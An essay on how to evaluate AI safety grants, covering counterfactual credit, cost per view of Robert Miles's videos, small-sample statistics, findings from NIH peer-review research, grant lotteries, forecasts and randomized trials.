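Suppose a fund pays for a test showing that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer delays the model, and no attack follows. The test may have saved many lives, or perhaps nobody would have attempted an attack. If the grant cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, then 999 times in 1,000 events would turn out the same without it. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1.4 million reruns of history with the grant and as many without it. Yet if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the grant would save eight million lives on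 average.

Evaluators therefore count intermediate results, such as papers, new researchers or citations by governments. These are easier to observe, but they matter only if they eventually reduce the risk.

### Delay, other funders and unpublished work

Even these nearer results can take years. GPAI Policy Lab, for example, wants to develop ways of proving how a developer trained an AI model. According to FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, the lab won't have usable prototypes until sometime between late 2027 and mid-2028, even if everything goes well. A reviewer who looked for outside users at the end of 2028 might be checking only six months after the prototypes were ready. Waiting until 2031 would be fairer, but the managers who chose the grant might have left by then, as happened at the LTFF.

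Credit is hard to assign when a grantee has several funders. In late 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Apollo has since grown to about 40 people, and Manifund estimates that it raised about $20 million in 2026, which would imply a tenfold return on the regrants. But Apollo had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the regrantors supplied only about 14% of the combined total. If the earlier funders would have given the extra $335,000, Apollo would have done much the same work without Manifund. Manifund acknowledges that the earlier money makes this success less exciting than some of its others.

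A reviewer can also miss good work because nobody published it, as Sempere did at first with some of the LTFF's grantees. FutureSearch reports that many AI companies and government institutes already privately use Transluce's tools for examining AI models, but seldom name Transluce when they publish their evaluations. A reviewer who counted public acknowledgements would therefore greatly underestimate how much these organizations use the tools.

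### When experts disagree about whether the work helps

People can disagree about whether a grant worked even when they know what it produced. Many safety funders have supported mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks this research was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. He made the remark in the discussion of *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026).

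If Shlegeris is right, a grant that drew ten talented researchers into interpretability did more harm than one that drew in nobody, but a reviewer who counted new researchers would rank the first grant higher. Better records would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the ten researchers would otherwise have done and how much that would have helped.

Townsend found no widely agreed measures of success in the field. Reviewers can at least ask experts separately whether the grantee did the work well and whether that kind of work is worth doing. An expert who dislikes interpretability could then still say that an interpretability paper was careful.

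### What did Robert Miles's videos cost per view?

The LTFF's $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos should be easy to evaluate, because anyone can look up their view counts. The nine videos Miles made in the following two years averaged 107,000 views, or 963,000 in total. Dividing $39,000 by 963,000 gives 4 cents a view.

Sempere assumed a grant every year to get 7 cents. Two grants of $39,000 would make the cost about 8 cents. But *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* lists Miles's second grant as $60,000, partly for helping other safety organisations with communication. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters.

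| Assumption | Money counted | Views counted | Cost per view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The first grant paid for everything | $39,000 | 963,000 | 4 cents |
| The LTFF gave $39,000 each year | $78,000 | 963,000 | 8 cents |
| Both real LTFF grants count in full | $99,000 | 963,000 | 10 cents |
| Both grants and two years of supporters' money count | $123,000 | 963,000 | 13 cents |
| The videos really cost $100,000 a year, including Miles's time | $200,000 | 963,000 | 21 cents |
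| Miles would have made six of the nine videos without the first grant | $39,000 | 321,000 | 12 cents |
| Miles would have made eight of them anyway | $39,000 | 107,000 | 36 cents |

If each funder gets credit in proportion to its money, the LTFF's cost per view is the same as every other funder's. If the videos cost $200,000 in total, the LTFF's $39,000 would earn it credit for about 188,000 views, at 21 cents each. But this method assumes that every dollar was needed to make the videos. If Miles would have made all nine anyway, the grant bought no extra views.

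Video views are also a poor measure of reduced risk, because a student who later becomes a safety researcher counts the same as someone who closes the video after ten seconds. Someone could even watch the whole video and decide to help build more powerful AI.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to account for some of these differences. They estimated how many minutes people had spent watching AI safety channels, then multiplied the minutes by three weights for the importance of the audience, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how far the evaluator agreed with it.

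Miles's channel drew about 31.6 million minutes of viewing over ten years at an estimated cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. At the world's average wage, a dollar would pay someone to watch for about 10 minutes. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises the figure from 32 to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. If he had given it a weight of 4, as he did for the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated films, the figure would be about 126.

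The high weight came partly from a survey of about 50 people, most of whom Abramovitch met at a couple of places in San Francisco. They all named Miles when asked about AI safety YouTubers, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. If the videos changed only those three careers, each change cost about $333,000, but if they changed 30, each cost about $33,000. A proper survey of safety researchers could narrow this range, which would be more useful to a funder than a more exact count of views.

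Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet so that others could change the numbers, and the creator of The Inside View, another channel, soon did. They had given his short videos a score of 18, and he calculated 389. He said they had underestimated the viewing time by a factor of ten. For the cost, Abramovitch counted 13 weeks of the creator's time at $2,000 a week, or $26,000, while the creator counted only the four weeks he had worked under a Manifund grant, or $8,000. The creator later rated the quality of these videos at 1, ten times Abramovitch's figure. Better data could correct the viewing time estimate, but the quality rating would still depend on whose judgement the reader trusted.

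### Why a good fund can look like a failure

If a fund relies on a few large successes, a review may cover too few grants to include one. Suppose each grant independently has a 1 in 50 chance of being a large success and otherwise achieves nothing. The chance that a review of 23 grants includes no large success is then 0.98^23, or about 63%.

Now suppose that each grant costs $40,000 and each large success is worth $5 million. The 23 grants cost $920,000 and produce $2.3 million of benefit on average, so the fund is an excellent use of money, even though a reviewer would usually find that every grant had failed.

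A worse fund, with one success in 100, would have no successes in 23 grants about 79% of the time. A donor who started out thinking a fund was equally likely to be the better or the worse one should still see a 44% chance that it is the better one after 23 failures. Telling the funds apart by counting large successes would take roughly 2,300 grants from each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The LTFF made about 820 grants in its history.

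Bad luck is a less plausible explanation when a larger programme has no large successes. Manifund has made 331 regrants, and if each had a 1-in-50 chance of a large success, the chance of having none would be only about 0.1%. Ordinary successes are easier to measure than large ones because they are more common. For example, Sempere's rate of 11 out of 23 is useful evidence of how often grantees did what the fund hoped, but it reveals little about how much good the best one did.

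A grant's outcome does not prove whether funding it was a good decision. A manager who funds a friend without reading the proposal has made a bad decision even if the friend does brilliant work. Sempere was at first disappointed by the success rate he estimated, but then thought it might show that the LTFF was taking the right amount of risk.

Braun wants the field to celebrate people who took on ambitious safety research that failed, as long as it was unlikely to do harm. Funders could treat their own failed grants the same way, but only if they can show what they believed when they made them, because otherwise they could describe any failure as a reasonable gamble.

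### What has research on science funding found?

Researchers have studied science funders that have made far more grants than any safety fund. These studies can show how much a small fund should trust its own scores.

In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier et al. (2018) copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about which were better. An application's score depended more on who read it than on what it proposed. But all 25 had eventually won NIH funding, and reviewers would probably have agreed more if the set had included some very weak applications.

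Reviewers' scores do predict results when a study covers enough grants. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) covered more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse went with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, even after adjusting for the researchers' past work. *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of those grants with scores in the best fifth. Within that group, the scores were poor at separating the more productive grants from the less productive ones.

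A small safety fund can therefore have some confidence when it rejects a very weak application. It should have much less confidence that a proposal averaging 2.6 is better than one averaging 2.4, even if only the first clears its threshold. This is especially true of the LTFF's later method, in which one manager did most of the evaluation.

Other researchers have compared applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups are very similar, so later differences are more likely to come from the money. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used this method and found that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%. This is probably because many of the rejected researchers found money elsewhere. A newcomer to AI safety has fewer other sources of funding,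 so a $40,000 grant could make a larger difference to them, but nobody has tested this on a comparable scale.

Winning a grant can also attract more money later, whatever the quality of the work. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found that early-career scientists in the Netherlands who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost, partly because some of the losers stopped applying. This is a reason for caution about Manifund's method of valuing grants by the money their recipients raise later. The first grant may have helped Apollo or Timaeus win the next one partly because later funders treated it as a sign of quality.

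*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant were more likely to leave the NIH system than those who narrowly won one, but those who stayed later published more influential work than the narrow winners. This may be partly because the less determined applicants had left, though the researchers concluded that this did not explain the whole gap. A safety fund that contacts only rejected applicants who are still in the field would make the same comparison, and might wrongly conclude that its money does harm.

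A few science funders choose some grants by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand first checks whether proposals for its Explorer Grants are suitable, then draws lots among those that pass. Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, surveyed its applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% approved of the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% approved of using one for other kinds of grant. Applicants who had won were more supportive than those who had lost.

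The survey measured opinion rather than the quality of the research, and its response rate was 39%. In *Journalism grants fund great work*, Cutts (2026) proposes a lottery for very small journalism grants, based on applicants' portfolios, mainly to make applying easier. A lottery could do the same for small safety grants, though a fund would still have to remove harmful projects before the draw.

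### Can forecasts show what a donation changes?

In 2026 FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate the effects of donations before anyone made them. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by one of its employees, covers 18 AI safety proposals. For each, the tool estimated the chance that a named outsider would take a costly public action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. It made separate estimates for no donation, a partial donation and the full amount requested.

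The table shows some of the results. The last column divides the full request by the gain in percentage points.

| Project | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Cost per point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ControlAI, which campaigns among politicians | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
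| Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |
| Transluce | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |

These costs cannot be used to rank the projects, because the projects' targets differ. ControlAI needed 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States to support its campaign statements, while AI Safety Camp needed recognised safety groups to adopt two pieces of its work. The camp may also do most of its good by bringing people into the field, which its target does not count.

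The forecasts are most useful for showing what other funders would do, which a donor would miss by considering only whether a project was good. Timaeus gained only three points because it had already merged into Resolution, which had plenty of money. Abram Demski, an independent researcher, appeared to need $144,000 for 2027, but a $100,000 transfer was already on the way.

Nobody can yet say how accurate the forecasts are. One commenter in Chen's list of open questions thinks AI is now superhuman at forecasting. Even if that is right, a reviewer will know by 2029 whether ControlAI reached its target with the money it received, but not what would have happened with a different amount. The estimated gain of 31 points could be badly wrong even if the forecast for the actual amount was good.

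### Better ways to test a fund's choices

A fund could start by having managers record their own forecasts when they approve a grant. A manager might write that a researcher has a 70% chance of publishing code by June 2028. Two forecasts per grant, at five minutes each, would take about 42 hours a year for 250 grants and cost $4,200 at $100 an hour. If the managers gave each of 100 results a 70% chance, about 61 to 79 of them should happen. A much lower number would show that the managers were too optimistic, which a single failure could not show.

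Forecasts can show whether managers are able to predict results, but not whether those results were valuable. To judge their value, a fund could ask experts to assess the finished work without telling them who funded it or how the managers had scored it. But experts in a small field will recognise some of the work, and they may disagree with each other as much as the NIH's reviewers did.

Adding raters reduces the disagreement, but slowly. If the correlation between two experts' ratings is *r*, the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of *k* experts is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.2, the correlation between the averages is 0.33 with two experts per group and 0.8 with 16. At $100 an hour, having 16 experts each spend two hours on a grant would cost $3,200, or 8% of a $40,000 grant. A fund could afford this for a small sample of grants but not for all of them.

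Most reviews also leave out the applications a fund rejected. In the discussion of Young (2026), *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Austin Chen said he thought the major errors of that period were failures to fund good projects rather than grants to bad ones. A fund cannot find such mistakes by reviewing only successful applicants. Following up with 100 applicants who narrowly missed funding, at two hours each, would cost $20,000. The fund would learn how many found other money, which would show how often its grants replace somebody else's, and which applicants gave up, which would show where its money might have mattered. Rejected applicants have less reason to reply, so the fund might need to pay them for their time.

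The most convincing test would be for a fund to choose at random among applications close to its funding bar. Suppose the fund wants to know whether its grants help people stay in AI safety, and expects 60% of grantees and 40% of rejected applicants to be in the field two years later. By the same statistical standard as before, it would need about 95 people in each group. If a tenth of the 911 applications the LTFF received in 2023 had been that close to the bar, it could have enrolled enough people in about two years at that rate.

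The 95 grants would cost $3.8 million at $40,000 each, but the fund would have spent that money on marginal grants anyway. Checking on all 190 people would add about $19,000 at one hour each. The fund would lose only the benefit of its managers' judgement about close calls, which the NIH studies suggest is small. It would have to tell applicants about the draw and keep strong and harmful proposals out of it. The results would cover only marginal applicants, and strong applicants might benefit more or less from a grant.

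Several funders could finish such a trial sooner by running it together. They would need to agree in advance on who was eligible and how to measure success, and make sure nobody rejected by one fund received similar funding from another. Manifund's Trace could not replace the trial, because it doesn't include rejected applications or results.

### Does measurement favour visible work?

Measuring results can also change what funders support. Abramovitch and Chen began with YouTube because the figures were easy to get, and expected policy work and technical research to be harder to measure. FutureSearch left out projects that did not fit the outcome it chose to measure, including Mox, a community space. If donors relied on such figures, a popular channel could attract money more easily than a researcher who privately persuades a company to fix a dangerous flaw.

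Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a similar problem in academic research. One researcher wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset or agreed measure of success. Another has data and early results for a popular English-language system. Reviewers can reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if they always choose on that basis, the smaller language stays neglected because nobody has studied it before. Trattner and LaRosa want funders to pay for the preparation such a question needs.

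Braun thinks that jobs and funding already discourage ambitious safety research. Shlegeris is less sure that the field needs more ambition, and thinks ambition made interpretability research worse. He wishes researchers had been more careful about how much progress they claimed towards ambitious goals. If he is right, some checking would help ambitious work too, as long as the checks suit it. For example, a fund could check after a year whether a researcher ran the planned experiments and reported the failures honestly, even if nobody has cited the result yet.
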